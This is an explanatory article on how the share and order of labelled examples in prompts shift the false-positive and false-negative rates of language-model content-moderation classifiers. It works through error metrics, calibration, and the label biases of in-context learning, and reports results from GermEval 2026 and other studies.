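# How the Balance and Order of Examples in a Prompt Change the Errors of AI Content Moderation

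## What is a prompt-based safety classifier, and how are its errors counted?

Content moderation means finding posts, comments, images or messages that break a website's rules, and then removing or restricting them. Large platforms combine human moderators with classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories such as harmful and harmless. A recent kind, the prompt-based safety classifier, gives a written prompt to a language model, the sort of system behind ChatGPT, and uses the model's answer as the classification. The prompt contains the rules, the post to judge, and often a few examples with their correct labels.

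Such a classifier can make two kinds of error, flagging a harmless post or letting a harmful one through. The share of harmful examples in the prompt and the order of the examples can change how often each error happens, even when the rules and the posts stay the same.

### A moderation prompt in full

Suppose a gardening forum wants to keep out personal insults. Its prompt might look like this:

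```
Decide whether the last post breaks the policy.
Answer with one word: safe or unsafe.

Policy: Members must not insult each other. Criticism of
someone's plants, methods or advice is allowed.

Post: Your advice about pruning in June cost me a rose bush.
Label: safe

Post: Only an idiot like you would plant mint in open ground.
Label: unsafe

Post: Those tomatoes look terrible. Have you tried less water?
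Label: safe

Post: Nobody here likes you, so take your begonias elsewhere.
Label: unsafe

Post: Did you even read the seed packet before you asked?
Label:
```

The prompt ends after the last "Label:", and the model supplies the next word. This is a few-shot prompt because it contains a few labelled examples. Without them, it would be a zero-shot prompt, and the model would have only the policy to guide it. Two of the four examples are unsafe, so the class balance (the proportions of harmful and harmless examples) is 50/50.

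In *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms*, Bonagiri, Li and colleagues (2025) write the same arrangement as a function. A zero-shot verdict depends on the item and the instructions, while a few-shot verdict also depends on a set of *k* examples, each labeled 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. To study balance and order, a researcher varies that set and holds everything else fixed.

Real prompts tend to be more formal than the gardeners'. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and then four to six short examples labelled 0 or 1. It recommends including both violating and permitted examples, close to the line between them. OpenAI's template puts two violating examples before two permitted ones, but the guide does not discuss the order.

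### Who uses such prompts, and why

Prompt-based classifiers are attractive mainly because a moderator can change the policy by editing a few sentences. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method as collecting thousands of labelled items and training a classifier on them. That classifier learns the policy only indirectly, from the labels, so a new rule requires new labels and retraining. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer supplies the policy together with the content. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, or a review site to find fake reviews. It also recommends the method for new harms that don't yet have enough samples to train a classifier.

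Bonagiri and colleagues similarly argue for using examples because dangerous challenges and conspiracy theories come and go, and labelling a large dataset for each is expensive. They found that language models given as few as eight examples could outperform two widely used commercial classifiers on YouTube videos. The models included GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-Mini, which are now several generations old.

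Other companies have since released systems of this type. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) presents a small model that takes the policy as a plain-language question, such as whether a post promotes physical violence. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B* takes a policy text and a piece of content, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) optionally accepts a custom policy. All of these are guard models, which are language models fine-tuned for safety classification. A general-purpose model can also classify content from a prompt.

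Despite this flexibility, OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model takes so much time and computing power that it is hard to run on everything on a platform. In some recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of total computing power for this kind of safety reasoning.

### From the model's output to a verdict

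The simplest way to get a verdict is to let the model write its answer and search the text for the label word, here "safe" or "unsafe". Gpt-oss-safeguard can return just a 0 or 1, or a structured record that also names the rule and gives a short reason.

The other way uses the probabilities behind the text. A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and before each token it computes a probability for every token it could produce. Say that after the last "Label:" the probability of "unsafe" is 0.42 and that of "safe" is 0.28. The remaining 0.30 belongs to tokens that are no use as a verdict. The software ignores those and rescales the two label words so that they sum to one:

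score = p(unsafe) / (p(unsafe) + p(safe)) = 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses this rescaling for guard models with various pairs of label words, such as "harmful" and "unharmful" or "yes" and "no". Shieldstral gets its score the same way, from "yes" and "no".

The system flags a post when its probability of being "unsafe" is above a threshold, and 0.5 is a common default. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* includes a borderline case in which someone on a children's educational platform asks for a scary story about people-eating monsters. The request scores 0.531, so the system flags it at a threshold of 0.3 or 0.5 but not at 0.7. A lower threshold catches more harmful posts but also wrongly flags more harmless ones, and a higher threshold does the reverse. The choice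 of threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is.

A score of 0.9 usually means a less than 90% chance that the post is harmful, because models tend to be overconfident. Liu and colleagues found this tendency when they tested nine guard models on twelve datasets. On one test set, several of the models gave most of their predictions, right or wrong, a confidence above 90%. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, found overconfidence in all six general-purpose models in the main comparison. When nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 changes very few verdicts. Thresholds also go out of date when models change. Zentropi warns users that its newer model is more confident on average than the previous one, so the old thresholds will not transfer directly.

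Sometimes no score is available. Hu could not obtain the label probabilities of gpt-5.4-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, because OpenAI's interface does not provide them. Hu had only the model's written verdict and its stated confidence.

### Two error rates and some other measures

Take a platform with 100,000 posts, of which 1% are harmful. Its classifier flags 5% of the harmless posts and misses 20% of the harmful ones. The counts come out like this:

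| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 800 (true positives) | 200 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Harmless posts | 4,950 (false positives) | 94,050 (true negatives) | 99,000 |

All the usual measures come from these four numbers.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all posts that are harmful | 1,000 / 100,000 = 1% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless posts that the system flags | 4,950 / 99,000 = 5% |
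| False-negative rate | Share of harmful posts that it does not flag | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |
| Recall | Share of harmful posts that it flags (one minus the false-negative rate) | 800 / 1,000 = 80% |
| Precision | Share of flagged posts that are harmful | 800 / 5,750 = 13.9% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R) | 0.237 |
| Accuracy | Share of all posts with the right verdict | 94,850 / 100,000 = 94.85% |

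With a false-positive rate of 5%, about six out of every seven flags are wrong. Harmless posts outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so the 5% of harmless posts that the classifier flags by mistake far outnumber the harmful posts it catches, even though it catches most of those.

### What prevalence does to the flags

The same classifier looks quite different on other mixtures of posts. Here the error rates stay at 5% and 20%, and only the prevalence changes:

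| Prevalence | Correct flags | Wrongful flags | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94.1% | 0.865 | 87.5% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64.0% | 0.711 | 93.5% |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 13.9% | 0.237 | 94.85% |
| 0.2% | 160 | 4,990 | 3.1% | 0.060 | 94.97% |

Researchers often test classifiers on sets that are half harmful, as in the top row of the table, but the share on real platforms is closer to the bottom rows. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20% to 0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, and that of adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07% to 0.08%. Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) explains that these figures count views, whereas the table counts posts, so a violating post that a million people see adds far more to Meta's figures than one that nobody sees. The figures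 also leave out the large amount of violating content that Meta removes before anyone views it. A classifier that checks every new post may therefore encounter a higher share of harmful ones, but that share would have to be enormously higher to come near the one in the top row.

Yet Meta reports that about 91% of its enforcement actions on Facebook were correct at the end of June 2026, and about 92% on Instagram. Precision that high at low prevalence requires a very low false-positive rate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives an idea of how low, reporting that around one removal in ten was a mistake but that mistaken removals came to less than 0.1% of all content. Both figures describe the same mistakes, divided by different totals. People produced hundreds of billions of items that quarter, so 0.1% of them would still be hundreds of millions.

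A classifier that wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts makes too many errors to remove posts on its own at that scale. One remedy is to run a cheap filter first. OpenAI uses small classifiers with high recall to pick out content that might be relevant, then applies the expensive model only to that content. This saves money and raises the prevalence of harmful posts among those the second model judges. Suppose a filter keeps 95% of the harmful posts in the 1% example and throws out 90% of the harmless ones. That leaves 950 harmful posts among 10,850, a prevalence of 8.8%. If the main classifier's error rates stayed the same, it would wrongly flag 495 posts instead of 4,950, and its precision would be about 61%. The error rates would probably change somewhat, since the harmless posts that survive a filter are the ones that look suspicious.

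The false-positive rate and the false-negative rate are each calculated from only one class of post, so a change in prevalence alone does not affect them. They are therefore better for comparing prompts across datasets.

### How accuracy and F1 hide the direction of error

Accuracy is a poor guide whenever one class is rare. If 1% of posts are harmful, a program that flags nothing is 99% accurate. The classifier in the example catches 800 harmful posts but is only 94.85% accurate.

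F1 is better in this respect, because a program that never flags anything has no true positives and gets an F1 of zero. But F1 has a problem of its own, which is easier to see in counts:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

For a given number of true positives, F1 depends only on the total number of wrongful flags and misses. A system with 300 wrongful flags and 100 misses therefore has the same F1 as one with 100 wrongful flags and 300 misses.

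Hu's benchmark shows that models with similar overall scores can make very different errors. Hu gave a range of models the same prompt and about 200 items from each of seven public safety datasets. Roughly half the items were harmful. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and Google's Gemma-2-9B had similar accuracies (84.7% and 82.7%) and similar F1 scores, averaged over the harmful and harmless classes (0.843 and 0.824). But gpt-4.1-mini flagged 5.7% of the harmless items and missed 24.9% of the harmful ones, while Gemma-2-9B flagged 27.2% and missed 7.5%. Their accuracies were still close because accuracy on a balanced test set is one minus the average of the two error rates. If both models kept these error rates on the platform with 100,000 posts, gpt-4.1-mini would produce about 5,640 wrongful flags and 249 misses, and Gemma-2-9B about 26,930 wrongful flags and 75 misses.

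Hu found wider gaps among other small models from 2024. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items, and OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful ones. If a miss is no worse than a wrongful flag, OLMo-2-7B's errors still do the least harm overall in Hu's comparison when at most 5% of the content is harmful, because it rarely flags anything harmless.

Newer models differ in the same way, though less. In Zentropi's 2026 test on hate speech, Claude Opus 4.6 and the version of Zentropi's own model that also accepts images both had an F1 of 0.87. Claude had a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.78, so it missed 2% of the hateful content and 22% of its flags were wrong. Zentropi's model had a recall of 0.82 and a precision of 0.93, so it missed 18% of the hateful content and 7% of its flags were wrong.

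### Recovering the false-positive rate from precision and recall

Many papers report precision and recall but not the false-positive rate. If they also give the prevalence, which is the share of harmful items in the test set, readers can calculate the false-positive rate. Let P be precision, R recall, q prevalence and N the number of items.

1. There are q × N harmful items, and the system flags a share R of them, so the true positives number R × q × N.
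2. True positives make up a share P of all flags, so for each true positive there are (1 − P) / P false positives. The false positives therefore number R × q × N × (1 − P) / P.
3. There are (1 − q) × N harmless items. Dividing the false positives by this number cancels N:

false-positive rate = R × q × (1 − P) / (P × (1 − q))

With the numbers from the example (P = 0.139, R = 0.8, q = 0.01), the result is 5%, as it should be. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses the same identity to study tools that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. It shows that if a tool has equal precision for two groups that reoffend at different rates, its false-positive and false-negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. Similarly, for a test set, a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8 mean a false-positive rate of 8.9% if half the items are harmful, and of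 1.0% if a tenth are.

So q must be the prevalence in the test set used to measure P and R, not on a platform. Precision and recall must be for the harmful class alone, because the derivation does not hold for averages over both classes. If a paper gives only F1 and recall for that class, precision is P = F1 × R / (2R − F1).

Rounding limits how exactly the false-positive rate can be calculated from reported precision and recall. A reported precision of 0.95 could be anything from 0.945 to 0.955. At a recall of 0.8 on a balanced test set, the false-positive rate is then between 3.8% and 4.7%, so a difference of half a percentage point between two prompts could come from rounding alone.

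## Why would the mix and order of examples change a verdict?

Suppose the gardening forum replaces one of its two harmless examples with a third insult. The policy and the question about the seed packet stay the same, but the probability of "unsafe" may rise. The simplest explanation is that the examples add the same amount to the result for every post.

### The offset model

Such amounts are easier to add on a scale of log-odds. If p is the probability of "unsafe", the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5, positive above that and negative below it. The offset model splits them into two parts:

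log-odds of "unsafe" = score of the item + offset of the prompt

The score depends only on the post, and the offset depends only on the rest of the prompt, including the examples. The seed-packet post had a probability of 0.60, so its log-odds were 0.41. If another set of examples lowers the offset by 1, the log-odds fall to −0.59 and the probability falls to 0.36. At a threshold of 0.5, the system no longer flags the post. A post that starts at 0.99 falls only to 0.97, so a change of this size in the offset mostly affects verdicts on borderline posts.

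To see how this affects the error rates, suppose the scores of harmless posts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of −2, and those of harmful posts follow one with a mean of +2, both with a standard deviation of 1.5. The threshold stays at 0.5.

| Offset | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.3% | 25.2% | 13.8% |
| 0 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
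| +1 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 13.8% |
| +2 | 50.0% | 0.4% | 25.2% |

With an offset of +1, the system flags any post that scores above −1. This threshold is two thirds of a standard deviation above the harmless mean, so the system wrongly flags a quarter of harmless posts. It is also two standard deviations below the harmful mean, so the system misses few harmful posts. On the platform with 100,000 posts, of which 1% are harmful, raising the offset from 0 to +1 would catch 68 more harmful posts and wrongly flag about 16,000 more harmless ones.

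An offset is easy to undo because it doesn't change the ranking of the posts. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.73, where the log-odds are 1, brings both error rates back to 9.1%.

Examples can also change how well the model separates harmful posts from harmless ones, and a new threshold can't undo that. If confusing examples move the two mean scores closer together, to −1.5 and +1.5, both error rates rise to 15.9%. If good examples move them further apart, to −2.5 and +2.5, both fall to 4.8%. In the original setting, a random harmful post scores higher than a random harmless one 97% of the time, whatever the offset. With the means at −1.5 and +1.5, this falls to 92%.

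So when a new set of examples lowers one error rate and raises the other, the likely cause is an offset, and when both rates fall, the separation has improved. Real changes may well combine the two. In Hu's benchmark, gpt-4.1-mini and Gemma-2-9B differ in a similar way when given the same prompt. If their scores followed bell curves like these, the two classes would lie 2.3 standard deviations apart for gpt-4.1-mini and 2.0 for Gemma-2-9B, so most of the difference between the models would be an offset.

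### Three biases in GPT-3

The best-known evidence for an offset comes mainly from film reviews, not moderation. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, a few reviews labelled "Positive" or "Negative" and then a new review to label. With one negative example followed by one positive example, the version with 2.7 billion parameters labelled 88.5% of the new reviews correctly. When the researchers swapped the two examples, accuracy fell to 51.3%, close to guessing. Under the offset model, this lower accuracy would mean that GPT-3 gave nearly every review the same label.

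Zhao and colleagues traced such swings to three biases. One of these, majority-label bias, is the tendency to give the label most common among the examples. They varied the balance of four examples and counted how often GPT-3 answered "Positive" on a test set that was half positive. Its answers leaned heavily towards whichever label had more examples. When given only one example, GPT-3 often repeated that example's label, and on some tasks it did worse than with no examples.

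Recency bias is the tendency to repeat the label of the examples nearest the end of the prompt, and it could outweigh the label that most of the examples had. After three positive examples and then one negative, almost 90% of the answers were "Negative". The bias also appeared when GPT-3 completed factual statements. The model repeated the answers from all four examples too often, by 8.5 and 8.3 percentage points for the first two and by 14.3 and 16.1 for the last two.

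Common-token bias is a model's tendency to answer with words that were frequent in its training text. When GPT-3 sorted texts into 14 equally common topics, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". This bias comes from the label words, so a prompt can have an offset even if its examples are balanced.

According to Zhao and colleagues, the three biases together typically cause "a simple shift in the model's output distribution". For one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave too many reviews a high probability of "Positive", so the usual threshold of 0.5 produced many false positives. A threshold of 0.68, an offset of about 0.75 in log-odds, gave an accuracy of 94%. They propose contextual calibration, which estimates the offset and divides it out.

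Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the trade-off between errors more directly in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, using multiple-choice exam questions. They gave the model LLaMA-65B five solved questions as examples. When they rearranged the options so that the correct answer to every example was D, accuracy on new questions with the answer D rose from 59.5% to 77.2%. Accuracy on questions with the answer A, B or C fell from 64.4% to 58.1%. If the four answers are equally common, overall accuracy is about 63% in both cases.

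### The attention account

One explanation of these biases is based on how a language model processes its prompt. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. A head gives every position a weight, and the weights sum to one. Just before the verdict, some heads put much of their weight on the label words of the examples. If several examples have the same label, the weights on that label add up.

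In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) studied how two older models, Llama-7B and GPT-J, learn from examples in a prompt. They used five classification datasets, including one on hate speech, and replaced the real labels with "foo" and "bar" so that the models could learn what the labels meant only from the examples. Disabling twelve attention heads cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. They concluded that these heads compare the new item with each example and copy more of that example's label when the two are similar.

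Suppose a prompt has two "unsafe" and two "safe" examples, and the new post resembles the "unsafe" ones. Say each "unsafe" example gets a weight of 2 before rescaling, and each "safe" one gets 1. The "unsafe" labels then receive 4/6 of the attention, or 67%. Removing one "unsafe" example lowers that share to 2/4, or 50%.

Yu and Ananiadou tested this by starting with prompts that had two "bar" examples followed by two "foo" examples, where "foo" was also the right answer for the new item, and removing the last "foo" example. Total attention to the "foo" labels fell in the heads that promote "foo", and attention to the "bar" labels rose in the heads that promote "bar". The account predicts this, but it is weak evidence, because the attention weights must sum to one and removing a position would nearly always have this effect.

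A better test is to change the attention and see whether the bias changes. When Yu and Ananiadou strengthened the rarer label's contribution, the swings in accuracy from an unbalanced prompt shrank by 22% on average. For Llama-7B on the hate-speech data, the swings fell from 10 percentage points to 7. The attention of these heads therefore explains part of the majority-label bias, but most of the bias remained.

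On this account, recency bias arises because a label's weight depends partly on its position, and these heads give later labels more weight. Removing the effect of position from the twelve heads reduced the variation in accuracy between orders by only 17%. Yu and Ananiadou attribute much of the rest to earlier layers, which they did not modify.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, examined three newer small models. In Qwen3-4B, about ninety attention heads copy labels from examples that match the new item, and they favour later labels. But about two dozen other heads suppress the label that came last. Reordering the examples made no difference on average when these heads were working, but the model tended to give whichever label came last when they were disabled.

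In half of the prompts, though, reordering the same twelve examples moved the log-odds between the two labels by more than 1, as much as the offset that raised the false-positive rate from 9% to 25% in the table. These shifts cancelled out in the average only because they went in different directions in different prompts. A moderation team with a static set of examples uses one order for every post, so if the shift is similar from post to post, it won't average out.

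The opposing attention heads might also explain why the direction of the order effect varies. Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, report an "anti-recency bias" in Qwen2.5 models, which were biased against predicting the most recent labels. The attention account can explain either direction after the fact, but we can't use it to predict which one a new model will have.

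The weights also don't simply add up. Gao and Gao found that one head gave 18% of its attention to six matching labels and 19% to nine in a longer prompt. Among prompts of the same length, attention rose with the number of matching labels, but each extra label added less. Majority-label bias also arises outside attention, because the model's last feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, push towards the label that has appeared most often.

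Examples probably influence moderation verdicts less than they influence answers in experiments that use "foo" and "bar" as labels, because moderation labels already mean something. When Gao and Gao used meaningful words as labels, the examples accounted for only about half of the log-odds, and the words' meanings accounted for the rest. A moderation prompt also has a written policy, which their prompts lacked.

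### The Bayesian account

Another explanation is that the model uses the examples as evidence about what is likely to come next. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that a language model learns during training to infer what kind of document it is processing, because this helps it predict the next word. It infers what the examples in a prompt have in common in the same way. Xie and colleagues proved that such a model makes as few errors as possible given enough examples, assuming that the examples are independent and the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, a simple kind of random process.

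The share of harmful posts could be among the things that the model infers. Bayes' rule says how this share should affect a verdict. If π is the share of harmful posts expected before reading the new one, then:

log-odds of "unsafe" = ln(P(post | harmful) / P(post | harmless)) + ln(π / (1 − π))

This has the same form as the offset model. The part with the two probabilities depends on the post, and the offset is the log-odds of the expected share, which statisticians call the prior.

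A simple way to estimate the prior is to begin as if there had already been one harmful and one harmless example. After k harmful examples out of n, the estimate is (k + 1) / (n + 2). For a prompt with four examples, adding the resulting offset to the scores from the earlier illustration gives these error rates:

| Harmful examples out of four | Estimated share | Offset | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
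|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | −1.61 | 0.8% | 39.7% |
| 1 | 33% | −0.69 | 3.6% | 19.2% |
| 2 | 50% | 0 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 67% | +0.69 | 19.2% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 83% | +1.61 | 39.7% | 0.8% |

The Bayesian account also predicts that the offset grows with the number of examples, even when the balance stays the same. Three harmful examples out of four give an offset of +0.69, but twelve out of sixteen give +0.96, because a larger sample is better evidence. In the simplest version of the attention account, only the proportions matter, so the offset would be the same in both cases.

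There is fairly good evidence for this kind of updating on coin flips. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave language models sequences of heads and tails and compared the models' probabilities for the next flip with those from Bayes' rule. The models started out biased towards heads but updated roughly as the rule prescribes. The amount of attention had a negligible effect on the updating, which counts against the attention account, though a coin flip has no content for an attention head to match. In a similar test in *BayesBench* (2026), models also updated in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50% and larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%.

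Order is the main problem for this account. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in any order if the examples are independent, but the answers of Xie and colleagues' small models, trained on artificial text, changed with the order. Accuracy differed by 10 to 40% across the 24 possible orders of the same four examples. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a related requirement. If a model generates more examples and adds them to its prompt, its predictions should stay the same on average, because it has learned nothing new. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all violated this requirement in some settings, and Falck and colleagues concluded that these models do not learn from examples in a Bayesian way.

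Gupta and colleagues modified Bayes' rule in a way that partly explains the effect of order. The models they tested fitted the rule better when older coin flips counted for less, which makes sense if the coin may change over time. Before adding each new flip, the modified rule multiplies all earlier counts by a number γ below 1. With γ at 0.8, two harmless examples followed by two harmful ones give an estimated harmful share of 59%, and the reverse order gives 41%. In the running illustration, the false-positive rate would be 13.5% with the harmful examples last and 5.9% with them first.

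Discounting older examples can't easily explain GPT-3's behavior. For one "Negative" at the end to outweigh three "Positive" examples before it, γ would have to be below about 0.54, but Gupta and colleagues describe the discount in their models as slight. Discounting also can't explain an anti-recency bias, which would require older examples to count for more.

Tan and colleagues added examples to prompts for four two-class tasks, none of them moderation, and measured how the model's prior changed. An example moved the prior further towards its label when the model had considered that label unlikely. If this holds for moderation, two obvious insults and two borderline harmless posts may not balance each other out, even though the classes are split 50/50.

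Some recent results fit neither account well. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it word by word, can give every item the same label even when each label has the same number of examples. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports that the example labels still have an effect of 40 percentage points after calibration. This effect is more than a simple offset, so moving the threshold would probably not remove it.

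### Is it an error to follow the examples' ratio?

Repeating what has been frequent is often a good guess, although the word "bias" suggests a fault. Yan and colleagues counted words in the English Wikipedia and found that the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. A model that learns to predict such text will learn this pattern.

The ratio of harmful to harmless examples is useful information if the examples are a random sample of the posts that the classifier will judge. Suppose a post's wording is nine times as common among harmful posts as among harmless ones. If 50% of all posts are harmful, the chance that this one is harmful is 90%. If 10% are harmful, the chance is 50%, and if 1% are harmful, the chance is 8%. A classifier that ignored prevalence would be wrong about most posts of this kind on a typical platform.

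The ratio of hand-picked examples reflects a decision about the prompt and may be unrelated to prevalence. If a model took the even split in OpenAI's template to mean that half of all posts break the rules, it would start from the wrong prior. Statisticians call such a mismatch label shift. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, 2026) defines it as a change in the share of each class between training and use, while the items within each class keep the same characteristics. In that case, only the π term in the formula above is wrong, so the error is a pure offset.

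Even a random sample small enough to fit in a prompt gives little information about how common harmful posts are. If two of four randomly chosen examples are harmful, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 85%. Where 1% of posts are harmful, 92% of random samples of eight contain no harmful post. Such a prompt would suggest roughly the right prevalence but could not show the model what a violation looks like. Choosing examples that explain the policy therefore conflicts with choosing examples that represent the traffic.

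The right threshold also depends on how bad each kind of error is. A classifier with the correct prior for 1% prevalence and a threshold of 0.5 makes the fewest total errors, partly by letting many harmful posts through. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful flag, the right threshold is 0.01, which exactly cancels the effect of the prior. A team can make that choice openly by setting the threshold, whereas nobody chose an offset that comes from whichever examples happened to be in the prompt.

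A sentence stating the true prevalence may influence a model less than the examples next to it, at least in models of the generation that Gupta and colleagues tested. In their coin-flip experiment, the prompt stated what percentage of the time a coin landed on heads. Models without instruction training mostly gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80%, whatever the stated figure. Instruction-trained models did somewhat better, especially when the figure was 0% or 100%. Adding as few as three example flips brought the predictions noticeably closer to the true rate.

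## What happens to wrongful flags and misses when the examples are rebalanced or reordered?

In the most detailed test so far, four language models flagged fewer harmless German tweets and missed more harmful ones when their prompts contained a smaller share of harmful examples. Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026) ran this test in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* and also varied the order of the examples. Bonagiri and colleagues compared balanced with unbalanced examples in their study of YouTube videos, but their unbalanced examples were of a different kind, so the two studies' results are hard to compare.

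### The GermEval 2026 study

GermEval is a recurring competition in processing German text, hosted by the KONVENS conference. Its 2026 edition includes four tasks on harmful tweets (KONVENS, *Workshops, GermEval, Tutorials*). One of them was to find defamatory offences under Sections 185 to 187 of the German Criminal Code, which cover insults and damaging claims about a person. Of the 3,263 labelled tweets for this task, 415 (12.7%) are criminally relevant (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026, *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*).

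The tweets come from a right-wing extremist network, so the "harmless" class contains plenty of abuse that isn't criminal. One such tweet reads "Krankes Pack!" ("Sick rabble!"), which is presumably not criminal because it doesn't identify its target. Detecting hostility is therefore not enough, and a model has to learn which abuse is criminal. Below, "harmful" means criminally relevant under these sections.

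Gnadt and colleagues tested Google's Gemma-4 26B and the smaller Gemma-4 E4B, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B, and the European model EuroLLM 22B. For the tests of balance and order, the prompt broke the legal question into six steps, such as checking whether the tweet targets a person or a specific group and whether it disparages them. Eight labelled tweets followed, and then the tweet to judge. The models had to answer "True" or "False" immediately, with any reasoning mode switched off.

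For each tweet, the software chose eight examples by retrieving the most similar ones from the training data. In the balanced setting, half of them were harmful. In the proportional setting, the share of harmful examples matched the training data, which works out at one harmful and seven harmless. Gnadt and colleagues tested each balance with three orders: random, all harmful examples first, and all harmful examples last. They used cross-validation, in which the models judge each quarter of the tweets with examples from the other three.

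They settled on eight examples after trying 4, 8, 16 and 32. Going from four to eight raised the average F1 by 0.029. Three of the four models kept improving with more than eight, but longer prompts cost more to run.

### From balanced to proportional examples

Gnadt and colleagues report precision and recall averaged over the three orders. The table gives the error rates calculated from these averages, using the formula from the first section and a prevalence of 12.7%.

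| Model | False-positive rate, balanced | False-positive rate, proportional | False-negative rate, balanced | False-negative rate, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 26B | 14% | 9% | 28% | 39% |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 36% | 12% | 20% | 48% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 20% | 4% | 32% | 68% |
| EuroLLM 22B | 54% | 8% | 15% | 57% |

The false-positive rates are approximate because calculating them from average precision and recall doesn't give the exact average rate. The error here seems to be at most a few percentage points.

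All four models made fewer wrongful flags and more misses with proportional examples than with balanced ones. For Gemma-4 E4B, wrongful flags fell from about 1,030 to 330, while misses rose from about 80 to 200. EuroLLM changed the most. It flagged more than half of the harmless tweets with balanced examples and missed more than half of the harmful tweets with proportional ones.

Gemma-4 26B, the best of the four at the task, changed the least, possibly because its log-odds are more spread out, so that fewer tweets lie close to the threshold and the same offset changes fewer verdicts. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that this spread differs a lot between models, with a standard deviation among texts of the same class of 0.21 to 0.53 in models without post-training and 0.61 to 2.89 in models with it. Gnadt and colleagues recorded only the words "True" and "False", so their data can't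 confirm this explanation.

A balanced prompt is not a neutral one, as the results without any examples show. With the same six-step instructions and no examples, EuroLLM wrongly flagged about 90% of harmless tweets and missed 4% of harmful ones. Qwen did the opposite, wrongly flagging about 2% and missing 89%. Here is what happened when Gnadt and colleagues added eight balanced examples in random order:

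| Model | False-positive rate, no examples | False-positive rate, balanced examples | False-negative rate, no examples | False-negative rate, balanced examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 26B | 20% | 13% | 24% | 26% |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 62% | 34% | 11% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2% | 29% | 89% | 29% |
| EuroLLM 22B | 90% | 57% | 4% | 13% |

The same kind of example set made Qwen flag far more tweets and the other three models flag fewer. Each model seems to start with its own tendency to flag too much or too little, which comes from its training and the instructions, and the examples reduce this tendency without removing it. EuroLLM still flagged too much with balanced examples, so a prompt with mostly harmless examples partly corrected its existing over-flagging. For a model that starts out flagging too little, as Qwen did, the same prompt makes that problem worse.

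### Harmful examples first or last

If models lean towards the labels nearest the end of the prompt, putting the harmful examples last should reduce misses. It did so in three of the four models. These figures are averages over the two balances:

| Model | False-negative rate: harmful first | Random order | Harmful last | Precision: harmful first | Random order | Harmful last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
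| Gemma-4 26B | 37.6% | 32.5% | 29.8% | 50.2% | 45.0% | 43.1% |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 31.9% | 33.5% | 36.4% | 33.9% | 32.2% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 65.7% | 47.7% | 37.1% | 56.8% | 40.9% | 30.7% |
| EuroLLM 22B | 47.8% | 34.7% | 24.9% | 42.2% | 28.9% | 24.8% |

For Qwen, moving the harmful examples from the start to the end of the prompt cut the false-negative rate by nearly 29 percentage points. Precision fell from 57% to 31%, so a larger share of its flags were wrong. EuroLLM changed in the same way, and so did Gemma-4 26B, though much less. This table gives precision instead of the false-positive rate because the two balances differ so much that a rate calculated from their average would be badly off.

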